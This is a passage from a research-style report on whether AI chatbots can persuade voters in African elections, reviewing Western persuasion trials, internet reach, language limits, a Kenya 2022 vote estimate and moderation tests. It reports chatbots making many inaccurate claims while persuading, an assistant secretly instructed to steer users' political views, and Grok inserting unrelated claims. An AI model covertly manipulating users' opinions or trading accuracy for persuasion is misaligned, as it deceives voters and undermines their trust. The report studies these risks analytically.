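A related trial concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The effects were larger than in the presidential race, with double-digit shifts. Ordinary American campaigning also has larger effects on ballot measures than on presidential races.

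### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested which features make a chatbot more persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group.

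Conversation accounted for only part of this. A 200-word message that the model wrote in advance had about 70 percent of the effect of a conversation in one comparison, and about two-thirds in another. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no advantage for longer chats over a single basic argument. The British trials were far larger, so they are better evidence that conversation helps, but both results suggest that a good leaflet could have much of the persuasive effect of a chatbot.

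Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. The persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. For a small model that anyone can download, this raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. A covert operator could do the same, but would need data from thousands of earlier conversations to train the predictor.

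The chatbots persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, it was 27 percent more persuasive than when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values helped less, and some made the model less persuasive. Lin and colleagues found something similar in Canada, where telling the chatbots not to use facts cut the gap in support for Poilievre from 9.8 points to about 3.

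### Personalisation adds little

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising the chatbot. The simplest gave the model the participant's opinion and their reasons for it. The other two used models trained on conversations that came with details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that personalising the chatbot's arguments made no significant difference to vote choice.

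In these trials, giving a chatbot information about the voter beforehand made it little more persuasive, so a Kenyan party could give every voter the same chatbot and probably lose very little persuasive effect. The trials don't rule out a benefit from tailoring during the conversation, because even a chatbot that starts with no data can respond to what a voter tells it.

### Persuasion without accuracy

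Fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims in the British trials as accurate, but accuracy fell when models made more claims. The March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time when it was told to use facts, and 78 percent of the time otherwise. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points. Those conversations contained about 22 claims each, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

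False claims seem to be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. But an unscrupulous campaign also faces little penalty for inaccuracy. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people thought it had lied.

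In Lin's trials, chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning candidates, in every country and even with instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai think this may reflect imbalances in the information the models have. The models may well have even less information about a Malawian governor's record than about Poilievre's, so a chatbot told to be factual might invent more claims, which local fact-checkers would have to catch.

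### How much better than people?

The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in early 2025 were no more persuasive than short campaign videos, but newer models were. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In August 2025, four models raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, about 7 points more than a video, which raised it by 13.5.

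That is the only direct comparison with a video in these two experiments. The video on the other issue, the minimum wage, appeared as a blank page because of a technical fault, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier trial. The second experiment tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, without a human comparison. The video was also short, while the conversation lasted about seven turns and demanded much more of participants. If people were willing to spend that long, a party might show them several videos.

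The best evidence of uplift comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who had people and AI systems try to persuade British participants under the same conditions, by typing. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers who canvass for charities and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best performers in every group except the ordinary online workers.

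| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

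AI's lead seems to come from speed. It sent replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. A canvasser can say 54 words in about 20 seconds, so AI's lead might shrink or disappear if both sides spoke, but nobody in these trials tested that.

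### From opinions to actions

Chatbots can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to urge 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign a real petition, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

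The version of the chatbot that used facts changed the most opinions but gained the fewest signatures, though the difference between strategies was fairly small. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

An African party might therefore gain more by using a chatbot to mobilise its own supporters than to convert its rivals' supporters. But voting can involve a long walk and a queue, which is more effort than taking a minute to sign a petition at home. Nobody has compared a chatbot in a real election with text messages like those that barely raised turnout in Kenya in 2013.

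In another trial by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence. The canvassers normally do this work in person, so this result may also understate how persuasive they can be.

### How long the effects last

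About a third of the shift in the US election trial remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai. In the British trials of 2025, between 36 and 42 percent remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a result not statistically distinguishable from zero.

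AI's lead over humans shrank from nearly 6 points to 1.5. Some of the effect lasted, which suggests that participants weren't simply telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But a party that wants the full effect on polling day has to hold its conversations with voters in the last days of the campaign, when rivals are also competing for their attention, or hold them repeatedly.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

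In all of these trials, the researchers paid participants to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested the effect of giving a hidden political aim to a chatbot that people use for everyday tasks. They built a general assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups.

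For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the normal assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent interval about 0 to 0.069). Standard deviations (SD) let researchers compare effects measured on different scales, and they usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

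The AI system set up for covert persuasion brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it. Exposure was this low even though the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject that comes up far more easily than most. Abortion, for example, featured in 0.04 percent of conversations.

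### Why both results can be right

Survey experiments measure how far people move once they are in a persuasive conversation. This sets the share of people who pay attention, one term in the formula for votes moved, close to 100 percent. Velez and colleagues measured how far people move together with how often such conversations happen.

But rarity explains only part of the tenfold difference. Other estimates by Velez and colleagues make it possible to break the difference down roughly:

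| What people experienced | Effect on opinion, in SD |
|---|---:|
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |
| Hidden arguments, among people with an opening for one in the last day | 0.14 |
| Hidden arguments at any time in the eight weeks | 0.068 |
| Assignment to the hidden persuader, whether or not they heard it argue | 0.034 |

The first and largest drop probably reflects a weaker message, since the assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. The second probably reflects the effect fading over time. The last, from 0.068 to 0.034, occurred because only about half the group heard the assistant argue its assigned side. The 0.14 estimate is the least certain because it comes from an unplanned analysis of people who happened to raise a suitable subject just before the final survey.

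This breakdown suggests that more frequent hints alone would not achieve much. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. To persuade users more, the assistant would have to argue at length, and they would notice. Even when it was restrained, users rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about topics such as baseball, and the public noticed quickly.

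The result is a limited guide to African elections. It concerns a company that secretly steers its own product, but a Nigerian party can't change ChatGPT's instructions. The party would have to build its own chatbot and get people to talk to it, which is closer to the open conversation. A company could also train a model to persuade, instead of only giving it instructions. Participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

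The experiment is more useful as evidence of how rarely people discuss politics with an assistant. About 0.7 percent of conversations on the platform concerned the approaching 2026 midterm elections. The UK AI Security Institute reports a British survey in which 13 percent of eligible voters said they had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. The two figures are compatible because many people may ask about politics once or twice among hundreds of other questions.

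### The trial in Benin

The first trial of this kind in Africa took place around Benin's presidential election on 12 April 2026. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke et al., 2026) describes a plan to recruit about 3,000 students at two public universities and divide them equally among three groups. One group would get nothing, another would get a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, and the third would get the same chatbot and a fact-checking one called AskVera. Students could use the chatbots as much or as little as they liked from 2 April to 15 May, and the researchers would pay for this use and encourage it with prize quizzes.

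The researchers will compare the groups' political knowledge, turnout, choice of candidate, opinions and trust in institutions. The trial is due to run until June 2027, and no results appear to be public yet.

The trial can show whether access to a neutral assistant changes what students know or how they vote, but not what a chatbot with a political aim would do, because neither chatbot in the trial has one. A party's chatbot might sway votes even if the assistant does not, and any effect the assistant has on votes might come from better information.

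Trials elsewhere suggest that chatbots are most likely to change what people know. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a chatbot that answered questions about ballot measures. It improved their knowledge but had no clear effect on turnout or how they voted. In the UK AI Security Institute's trials with 2,858 people, chatbots raised political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

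The Benin trial could also miss a modest effect on votes. If about half of the students in each group vote, a comparison of two groups of 1,000 can reliably detect only turnout differences of about 6 percentage points or more, and the effects in the US election trial were smaller than that. Students who ignored their chatbot would also make any measured effect smaller.

The record of what students asked will perhaps be the most useful result for judging persuasion. It will show how often young, educated Africans with free access to a chatbot raise politics during an election, which no survey experiment can measure. The quizzes will inflate that number, and students are probably keener chatbot users than most voters, so it is best treated as an upper estimate for the country.

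No published trial seems to have tested a persuasive chatbot on African voters. In *Russian Disinformation in Kenya*, Arbuzova, Berlin and Olofsgård (2026) registered an experiment on warnings about foreign disinformation, which concerns how people resist influence, not whether AI persuades them. Adivor describes CitiBot, which gave voters civic information on WhatsApp and Telegram during the 2024 election in Nigeria's Edo State, but it was a public service, not an experiment.

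### Would the results carry over to African voters?

The Western results would apply most directly where many voters are uncommitted. The chatbots moved few votes in the United States, where most people had firm views of Trump, and more in Canada and Poland. AI also outperformed human persuaders by a somewhat larger margin among people who knew less about the issue. So chatbots, like ordinary campaign messages, might be most persuasive in races with little-known candidates. No trial has tested whether a chatbot's facts about policy can win over people who vote for ethnic reasons.

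Voters also have to be willing to talk, and fewer than 1 percent of people accepted Chen and colleagues' paid offer on Facebook. If a party did about as well in an electorate of 10 million, it would talk with about 100,000 people. A 5-point gain among them, like the pro-Carney chatbot's, would be worth 5,000 votes. If the conversations took place a month before the election and a third of the effect lasted, the gain would be about 1,700 votes.

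AI has an advantage in scale because it can hold many conversations without a large staff. The median conversation in the later British trials lasted 14 minutes. At that length, 100,000 conversations would take human staff about 23,000 hours. A party with thousands of volunteers could manage that, but a small party or a foreign operator probably could not.

Some evidence suggests that Africans with little previous access to AI will talk to a chatbot, at least about subjects other than politics. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes a WhatsApp chatbot that the charity offered to 832 people receiving cash grants in rural Rwanda. They sent 21,000 messages between November 2025 and April 2026, or about 25 each, on subjects including marriage, a child's cough and market prices. The chatbot was useful and came from an organisation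 that had just given them about $1,000, so they had more reason to reply than someone who gets a message from an unknown number.

That difference also affects trust. According to Nature Asia, participants in Lin's trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still did. But they were dealing with researchers, not with a party they disliked. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them to change their mind, and reports penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short general warning before a conversation also gave people some protection. A chatbot that posed as a neighbour would avoid these reactions until somebody exposed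 it.

Language could weaken AI's persuasive advantage over humans, which depends on quickly delivering many relevant claims in text that people read easily. GiveDirectly found that models' Kinyarwanda was often poor, that voice messages were slow and unreliable, and that the chatbot had much more information about the capital than about villages. AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections* reports that some chatbots confidently gave wrong answers when asked in French and Wolof about Senegal's 2024 legislative elections. Newer models have probably improved. But a voter who prefers voice notes would need about two minutes to listen to a 294-word reply, and a local canvasser can talk just as fast.

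Most of these trials expose people to only one side. If both parties in Canada had used chatbots on equal numbers of similar voters, gains of 7.2 points for Poilievre and 5.0 for his opponent would have left him with a net gain of about 2 points among those voters. This assumes that the effects simply cancel, which nobody has tested. African parties can all subscribe to the same models, so a lasting advantage is more likely to come from money for phone data and advertising, or from control of the networks that carry the messages. For example, a ruling party could gain an advantage by blocking its opponents' chatbot, even if its own were no better.

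## How many African voters could AI persuasion reach, and in which languages?

A chatbot can talk only with people who are online, roughly half the adults in Kenya and far fewer in countries such as Chad and Madagascar. Radio, relatives and party workers can spread a message to many more people, but they pass on little of what makes a chatbot persuasive. Under mid-range assumptions, a party chatbot would have gained about 6,000 votes in Kenya's 2022 presidential election, which William Ruto won by about 233,000.

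### Who is online

ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) estimates that 36 percent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025. The ITU, a United Nations agency, puts Egypt and most of north Africa in its Arab States region, where the share is 70 percent. It had earlier estimated 38 percent for the Africa region in 2024, according to Nairametrics' *Only 38% of Africa's population used internet in 2024* (2025). The lower figure for 2025 is unlikely to mean that people went offline, since the ITU revises its past estimates when new data arrive.

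Most Africans who are offline live within range of a signal. Mobile broadband covers 92 percent of Africans, but only 28 percent use it on their own device, according to figures from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, reported in allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). GSMA blames the gap on the price of phones, limited digital skills and a lack of local content.

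Figures for individual countries are hard to compare because they measure different things. The Communications Authority of Kenya's *Analytical Report on ICT Based on the 2023/24 Kenya Housing Survey* (2025) counts internet users aged three and over in a sample of more than 25,000 households. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 27.4 million users, or about 48 percent of Kenyans. Afrobarometer (2025), a pan-African survey network, has data on whether Kenyan adults' phones can connect to the internet. Good Governance Africa, a research organisation, uses Afrobarometer data to compare how many adults get news online.

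| Country | Share | What it measures | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Kenya, 2024 | 35% | Internet users aged 3 and over | Communications Authority of Kenya |
| Kenya, 2025 | 48% | Internet users of any age | DataReportal |
| Kenya, 2024 | 61% | Adults in the sample whose phone has internet access | Afrobarometer |
| Benin | 32% | Internet access | *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* |
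| Chad, Malawi, Uganda | 24% each | Adults who use digital media for news | Good Governance Africa |
| Madagascar | 13% | Adults who use digital media for news | Good Governance Africa |

The 35 percent figure for Kenya understates internet use among voters because it includes small children, who rarely go online. The share online is 59 percent among people aged 25 to 34, 40 percent among those aged 45 to 54, and 17 percent among those aged 65 to 74. Given how young Kenya's adults are, these rates imply that between 45 and 50 percent of them were online in 2024.

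Internet users differ from the wider electorate in where they live and how educated they are. In Nairobi, 65 percent of people use the internet, compared with 9 percent in West Pokot, a poor county in north-west Kenya. Among Kenyans with higher education, 92 percent are online, compared with 17 percent of those who only finished primary school. In a country with regional strongholds, a chatbot may therefore reach one candidate's supporters much more easily than another's. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a campaign could exploit such gaps to mobilise or discourage voters in one region while people elsewhere see nothing.

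### Where people get their news

Radio is still the most common source of news. In the 38 countries covered by Afrobarometer's *How Africans get their news is changing*, 59 percent of adults get news from the radio at least a few times a week. The figure is 53 percent for television, 50 percent for social media, 38 percent for other internet sources and 13 percent for newspapers. Radio has the widest reach among women, rural people and the poor, but its audience has shrunk by 10 percentage points in a decade across 28 countries with comparable data.

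Half of adults get news from social media, although only 36 percent of people are online. The two surveys cover different countries, and Afrobarometer leaves out children, so the figures are not directly comparable. Some people may also count posts they see on somebody else's phone.

The total audience for news has barely changed over the decade, so social media seems to have replaced radio for some people more than it has brought news to people who had none. An operator who moves from radio to Facebook would reach some of the same people.

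Getting news from social media has spread much faster in some African countries than in others. Between 2014 and 2023, the share of people who regularly do so rose by 49 percentage points in Cameroon but only 6 in Nigeria and 8 in Uganda, according to Good Authority's *Africa's digital media boom and digital divide*. In Kenya, social media has overtaken television and radio as the most common main source of news. Khusoko, a Kenyan business site, cites a 2024 national survey in which 33 percent of people named social media, 31 percent television and 26 percent radio.

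Khusoko also reports that 62 percent of the Reuters Institute's Kenyan sample used WhatsApp for news in 2026, up 16 percentage points in a year. But the survey covers mainly English speakers, who probably have better internet access than most Kenyan voters.

Reliable figures on chatbot use are much scarcer. Civic groups have offered voters chatbots in several elections. Besides Nigeria's CitiBot, Adivor describes Thoko the Bot, which the South African think-tank Rivonia Circle designed to answer voters' questions. So a party could build one too, but it is unclear whether many people would use it.

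### How messages travel offline

In 1955, the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued that the media influence many people through better-informed acquaintances who pass on what they have read or heard. Schroeder and colleagues apply this idea to the minority of Africans who are online, who can pass on what they see to people who are offline. Parties in Ghana and Nigeria already use WhatsApp to organise campaigns, so an argument posted in a party group can reach a village through the party's local agent. Relatives abroad can also spread political messages. In one study of Malian Twitter, accounts in the diaspora produced a substantial share of the posts.

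According to Kenya's housing survey, 35 percent of individuals use the internet, but 62 percent of households contain someone who does. In rural areas the figures are 25 and 49 percent. This suggests that a campaign could reach many offline voters through someone they live with, who could show them a message or repeat it.

The best evidence that people pass on election material comes from the free newspaper in Mozambique, which seemed to raise turnout even among people the researchers had not targeted. This is evidence about turnout, not about online arguments for a candidate. Schroeder and colleagues explain why online claims might spread the same way, but they don't measure whether they do.

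An article from Good Governance Africa describes how fake audio could reach voters through community radio. Listeners send stations voice notes on WhatsApp, and producers sometimes broadcast them unchecked during phone-in programmes. A fake voice note could therefore reach a station's whole audience by fooling one hurried producer. This is plausible, but the article does not identify a fake that spread this way. One of its main examples, a probably spliced clip of Atiku Abubakar, shows that audio spreads quickly on WhatsApp but is not evidence that AI helps it spread.

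Relatively few people start these chains. In Afrobarometer's surveys, 6 percent of adults had posted about politics or community affairs on social media in the past year, and 6 percent, perhaps many of them the same people, had contacted the media. In a town of 10,000 adults, 600 people would have posted. An operator who could maintain 60 convincing fake residents would increase the apparent number of people posting by a tenth, and the number of posts by more than that if the fake residents posted more often than the real ones. This is one reason to take the threat of a false consensus seriously even where few people are online.

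### What gets lost on the way

The many facts that made chatbots persuasive in the British trials are hard to pass on. Suppose a chatbot spends ten minutes convincing a student in Kisumu that a candidate will raise the price of fertiliser. When she mentions this to her father, he hears one claim instead of the twenty she heard. If he objects that the candidate promised the opposite, she may not remember the chatbot's answer.

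But he hears the claim from his daughter, whom he trusts more than a party's chatbot. He may never learn that a chatbot was involved, and so have no reason to discount what she says. Nobody has measured whether the added trust outweighs the lost detail.

The effect on uplift is easier to predict. If the daughter passes on only the main claim, and a human canvasser would have made the same claim to her, her father hears the same thing either way. Indirect reach therefore increases the number of votes a message might change, but it tends to erase any advantage from AI writing the message better. AI would still help if it persuaded more of the people who receive the message directly.

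Online fact-checks may also fail to reach people who heard the false claim at a market. Schroeder and colleagues add that journalists and election observers who use social media to gauge public opinion could mistake a campaign among the minority who are online for the view of the whole country.

### Which languages models can write

Models write some African languages much better than others. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported the model's results on a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages. The model scored nearly as well in Swahili as in French, but about ten percentage points lower in Yoruba, a major language of south-western Nigeria. The exam did not include Hausa, Amharic or Kinyarwanda.

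It is also a multiple-choice exam, so it tests whether a model understands a language, not whether a native speaker would find its writing natural. The Rwandan cash-transfer project found in 2025 and 2026 that models' Kinyarwanda was often poor in real conversations. Election monitors have mostly checked whether chatbots' answers are correct, and a chatbot could give correct answers in unnatural language. Democracy Reporting International's *Bots on Ballots*, for example, describes a test before Ghana's 2024 election that put eleven questions to four chatbots in English and four Ghanaian languages.

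A model's language mistakes matter more in a chatbot than in a leaflet or voice note. A party worker who speaks Hausa can correct the draft of a leaflet in a few minutes. A chatbot has to get the language right without help, because nobody can check hundreds of thousands of live conversations. It also has to understand voters who mix languages, as young people in Nairobi do when they speak Sheng, a slang based on Swahili and English.

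For now, language is probably a smaller obstacle in Kenya than these weaknesses suggest. Kenyans who are online are disproportionately educated and urban, and most can read English or Swahili, which models write well. The voters who most need a chatbot that uses the Turkana or Pokot language are mostly offline. Language will matter more as they get smartphones, or if campaigns start to phone them.

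### Voice

Voice matters most for people who cannot read easily, and it involves two different tasks. The simpler one is making a recording and sending it out. According to Good Governance Africa, making one takes a few seconds of speech from the person being imitated and a subscription to a commercial service, which can imitate regional accents. An operator can also play the recording to a native speaker and try again if it sounds wrong.

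Fact-checkers may find such recordings hard to expose. In Ghana's 2024 election, three detection tools gave inconsistent results, and fact-checkers had to compare viral clips with earlier interviews by ear. Good Governance Africa says standard tools are worse at detecting cloned voices in African languages because they were not built for those languages.

Some broadcasters already use synthetic voices openly. Farm Radio's *Radio and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes an AI presenter on Cape Town's Heart FM and a Lagos station that has no human presenters. A party could fill a radio schedule cheaply this way, but it would still need a frequency and listeners.

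Live conversation is much harder. The model has to understand a voter's dialect over a bad line, perhaps with a radio playing in the background, and then reply without a long pause. It also has to get the tones right in languages such as Yoruba, where *ọkọ*, for example, can mean a husband, a hoe or a vehicle, depending on the tone. Many people leave out the tone marks when they type, and readers work out the meaning from context, but a model that speaks has to choose a tone, and listeners will hear any mistake.

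Speech also removes AI's advantage of writing faster than people. Spoken AI might therefore reach many more voters than written AI, but persuade each of them less.

### An estimate for Kenya's 2022 election

Kenya had 22.1 million registered voters in August 2022, and about 14.3 million of them voted. Ruto beat Raila Odinga by 233,211 votes and finished only about 70,000 votes above the 50 percent he needed to avoid a second round. If about 70,000 people had switched from Ruto to Odinga, there would have been a second round. About 117,000 switching would have put Odinga ahead, because each switch changes the margin by two votes.

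Suppose Odinga's campaign had used a chatbot as persuasive as those in the recent trials. A changed opinion counts only if the person votes, so the calculation starts from the 14.3 million who did:

votes gained = 14.3 million × share online × share of those who talk to the chatbot × change in vote among them

The inputs are assumptions, some of them better founded than others:

- **Share online:** 50 percent, slightly above the estimate for adults in 2024. This assumes that people who are online are as likely to vote as everyone else.
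- **Uptake:** 1, 4 or 13 percent of online voters. The low value is roughly the response to Chen and colleagues' paid offer on Facebook, and assumes that every online voter sees the invitation. The high value is the share of British voters who said they had consulted a chatbot about their vote in the week before the 2024 election. The middle value is a guess.
- **Effect:** 0.5, 2 or 7 percentage points. The low and middle values are roughly what would remain of the American and Canadian effects if they faded to a third by polling day. The high value is the larger Canadian effect with no fading.

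With these inputs, Odinga would have gained the following numbers of votes:

| Uptake among online voters | 0.5-point effect | 2-point effect | 7-point effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 400 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| 4% | 1,400 | 5,700 | 20,000 |
| 13% | 4,600 | 19,000 | 65,000 |

Even the highest number is slightly too small to force a second round. If 61 percent of voters had been online, it would rise to about 79,000, enough to force a second round but not to reverse the result. That would require more than a million people to talk with one party's chatbot just before the election and all respond as strongly as paid Canadian participants did.

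Uptake and effect matter about equally in this calculation. Raising either from its lowest to its highest value multiplies the votes gained by 13 or 14, while raising the share online from 35 to 61 percent multiplies them by only 1.7. Uptake is more uncertain, because no one has measured how many African voters would talk to a party's chatbot. A party can also time its conversations to limit how much the effect fades, but it cannot make people reply.

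Only part of these gains would be uplift, because people could hold the same conversations. In the middle case, the chatbot would hold 286,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, these would take volunteers about 67,000 hours, which 560 people could cover by working four hours a day for a month. A major party that recruits agents for Kenya's 46,000 polling stations could find that many volunteers. In the British trials, AI's lead over professional canvassers made up a little under half of its effect. If the same were true in Kenya, about 2,600 of the 5,700 votes would be uplift, or all 5,700 for a party without volunteers.

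These numbers could be somewhat higher if people who talked to the chatbot repeated its arguments to others. If each of them told two other voters, and those voters moved a fifth as much, the middle estimate would rise from 5,700 to about 8,000 votes. Both values are guesses, but they would have to be far larger to change who won.

### If both candidates have a chatbot

Ruto's campaign could have subscribed to the same model. If both campaigns' chatbots talked to equal numbers of similar voters and were equally persuasive, the gains should cancel out.

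A small advantage could remain if one side's arguments worked better. The two Canadian candidates' chatbots differed by 2.2 points in their persuasive effect. If that gap faded to a third of its size, it would amount to about 2,100 votes in Kenya at 4 percent uptake. With 13 percent uptake and no fading, it would amount to about 20,000.

A candidate whose chatbot reached more voters would gain in the same way. If one candidate's chatbot reached 4 percent of online voters and the other's reached 2 percent, and each had an effect of 2 points, the first candidate would gain a net 2,900 votes or so.

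### What could change the estimate soonest

Cheaper data would probably change the reach of AI persuasion least in Kenya. According to *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, a gigabyte costs people in sub-Saharan Africa an average of 2.4 percent of their monthly income. That is expensive for anyone who watches videos, but a text conversation might use only a thousandth of a gigabyte. The cost of data is therefore unlikely to stop people who are already online from talking to a chatbot.

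Cheaper data and phones would bring more people online, but even if every Kenyan voter were online, the estimates in the table would only double. Some of this growth in users has probably happened already. Kenyan internet traffic tripled between 2023 and 2025, from 1.74 billion to 5.19 billion gigabytes (Bosire, 2026, *Kenya internet demand surges to 5.19 billion GB as network capacity stalls*), but existing users watching more video could account for much of that rise.

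Internet use has more room to grow in the poorest countries. ITU (2026) puts the median price of a basic mobile data plan in the least developed countries at 6.1 percent of average income, about three times the international target of 2 percent. Only 32 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet.

AI inside WhatsApp could make a difference sooner, because it could raise uptake. The Benin researchers note that people who go online only by phone often rely on one or two apps. They wouldn't have to install anything to use a chatbot that appears as another WhatsApp contact, and both the Benin trial and the Rwandan cash-transfer project have already used one. If this raised uptake in Kenya from 4 to 13 percent, the middle estimate would rise from 5,700 votes to 19,000. But voters would still have to choose to message a party. An assistant provided by WhatsApp itself might become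 far more popular without arguing for any candidate.

Synthetic-voice calls could reach the most new people. About nine in ten Kenyans aged 25 to 64 own a mobile phone, and a call works on the cheapest handset. If a campaign could call 90 percent of voters, and uptake and effect stayed at their middle values, it would gain about 10,300 votes. That estimate may be too high, since people can hang up on an unknown caller and nobody has tested how well such calls persuade. The increase in reach would be similar in low-income countries, where 57 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, but it would include many voters whom no chatbot can currently reach.

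## Do gaps in platform moderation increase what AI adds?

Gaps in moderation help anyone who wants to mislead voters, whether or not they use AI. They give AI users an extra advantage mainly where a platform removes copied posts but misses reworded ones, as X did in Rwanda. Most of the known African operations that posted AI text in bulk seem to have failed because few people noticed their posts, not because a platform removed them.

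Moderation means finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. Software scans posts, and human moderators review some of what the software or users flag. Tests suggest that both the software and the moderators often fail in Africa.

### Ads that called for murder

Global Witness, a British campaign group, tests platforms by submitting violent ads and withdrawing them before anyone can see them. *'Now is the time to kill'* describes a test with 12 real examples of hate speech in Amharic, Ethiopia's main language, some of which called for people to be killed or starved. Facebook approved all 12. Global Witness told the company, waited a week and submitted two more, which Facebook also approved.

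The group got similar results in Kenya and South Africa. If each translation counts as a separate ad, the platforms approved 304 of 308:

| Test | Platforms | Ads sent to each | Approved in total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ethiopia, 2022 | Facebook | 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Kenya, 2022 | Facebook | 20 | 20 of 20 |
| South Africa, June 2023 | Facebook, TikTok, YouTube | 38 | 112 of 114 |
| South Africa, December 2023 | Facebook, TikTok, X, YouTube | 40 | 158 of 160 |

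In Kenya, Facebook immediately approved 17 ads and held back three in English for bad grammar and swearing, according to Nation's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech*. Facebook approved those three, with the hate speech intact, after Global Witness corrected the grammar and removed several swear words. Meta later told the group's partner that it had improved its systems and removed thousands of pieces of hate speech during the election. Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022) criticizes Meta for not saying how much had got through.

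Global Witness' *We need to kill them* (2023) describes South African ads that attacked migrants. Facebook rejected one of them in English and Afrikaans but approved it in Xhosa and Zulu, which suggests a language gap, though this is only one ad. Another set of ads, in December, attacked women journalists. YouTube approved all 40 but restricted 21 to some audiences. TikTok told Global Witness that its software had correctly flagged the ads but a human moderator had wrongly overruled it, so better software would not have been enough to stop them.

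These tests probably overstate how much hate speech stays online. Meta says it can review an ad again after it goes live, but the test ads never went live. Facebook had already removed ordinary posts containing seven of the 12 Ethiopian examples after people reported them. The tests also don't measure how well platforms find fake accounts or false claims, which matter more than hate speech in most influence operations.

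They do show that AI could have added little at this stage. People wrote these ads, did not try to disguise them, and got nearly 99 percent of them approved.

### TikTok before Kenya's 2022 election

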